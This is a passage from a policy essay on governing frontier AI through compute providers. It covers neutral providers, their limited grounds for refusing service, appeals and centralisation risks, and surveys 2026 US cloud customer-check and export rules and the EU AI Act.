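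A neutral compute provider has to accept every developer on the same terms, or it could favor some developers over others, as an integrated company can. But a provider that enforces safety rules has to refuse some developers. If it had wide discretion over whom to refuse, a rejected lab could claim the provider was punishing it for using a competitor, and a court would struggle to tell whether that was true. With no discretion, the provider would have to keep serving a lab it had good reason to think dangerous.

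The law could reduce the conflict by making service the default and listing the only grounds for refusal, such as a false identity, an undeclared training run, a missing audit certificate or a regulator's order. The provider would then mostly check documents and carry out decisions made by others. An emergency power could let it pause a workload for a few days while a regulator decided whether to extend the pause. Limiting refusals to the listed grounds would make the provider fairer, but it could no longer act on a well-founded suspicion that fitted none of them.

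Heim and colleagues also want developers to be able to appeal and correct the problem. Appeals would have to be fast, because a lab with a four-month lead would lose half of that lead during a two-month appeal, even if it won.

A single provider would keep labs from shopping around for the laxest safety terms, but it would have power over every frontier lab, and hackers who broke into its systems could reach all the labs' models. The provider could also raise prices, so a regulator would have to control those too. A government could pressure it to cut off a lab for political reasons. In its dispute with Anthropic over military uses, for example, the Defense Department would have had a much stronger threat if one company had supplied all the labs' compute.

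Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks of controlling AI through compute. They propose safeguards, including leaving small-scale computing alone, using these controls only where acting before harm occurs is justified, and reviewing the controls periodically. They also mention multiparty control, which would require several parties to agree to a risky training run. Several neutral providers under one law, with the same auditors and the same appeals body, would avoid some of the dangers of a monopoly while leaving providers little room to compete through lax safety terms.

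### Rules on checking cloud customers in 2026

American policy has concentrated on foreign customers, above all Chinese ones. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and send the department annual certifications. The companies would also have had to report when foreigners trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The proposal carried out parts of two executive orders, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology*. President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's AI order, in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a copy of the proposal from March 2025, lists it as not enacted.

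For many years the department did not treat renting out compute as an export, so its limits on selling chips to China did not cover remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 to change that (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The Senate had still not passed the bill when ABP Live reported on it in November. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, but not the remote-access bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but not require them to (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

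The Commerce Department has moved faster than Congress. In January 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security changed how it reviews applications to export certain chips to China. One condition in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is that the final recipient must use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

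On 16 November the bureau issued a rule on overseas data centres. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that exporters will need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China and 21 other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. The rule took effect on publication, and affected data centres have 90 days from then to obtain a licence. Exporters must also find out who owns the data centres' customers.

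These measures give American companies experience in checking customers and make it harder to avoid a domestic rule by renting compute abroad. But they cover who uses the compute, not whether a model is safe, so none of them would require Amazon to ask Anthropic for test results. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend customer checks to American frontier developers, but the new state safety laws apply to the developers themselves.

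The EU's AI Act likewise puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the companies that develop them. Heim and colleagues criticised it before its adoption for lacking practical ways to detect violations, such as random inspections. The AI Office can now demand information from developers, but that is different from having a cloud company measure their training runs and check what they report. A neutral provider that wanted to suspend an American or European lab for skipping a safety test would have to rely mainly on its own contract with that lab.
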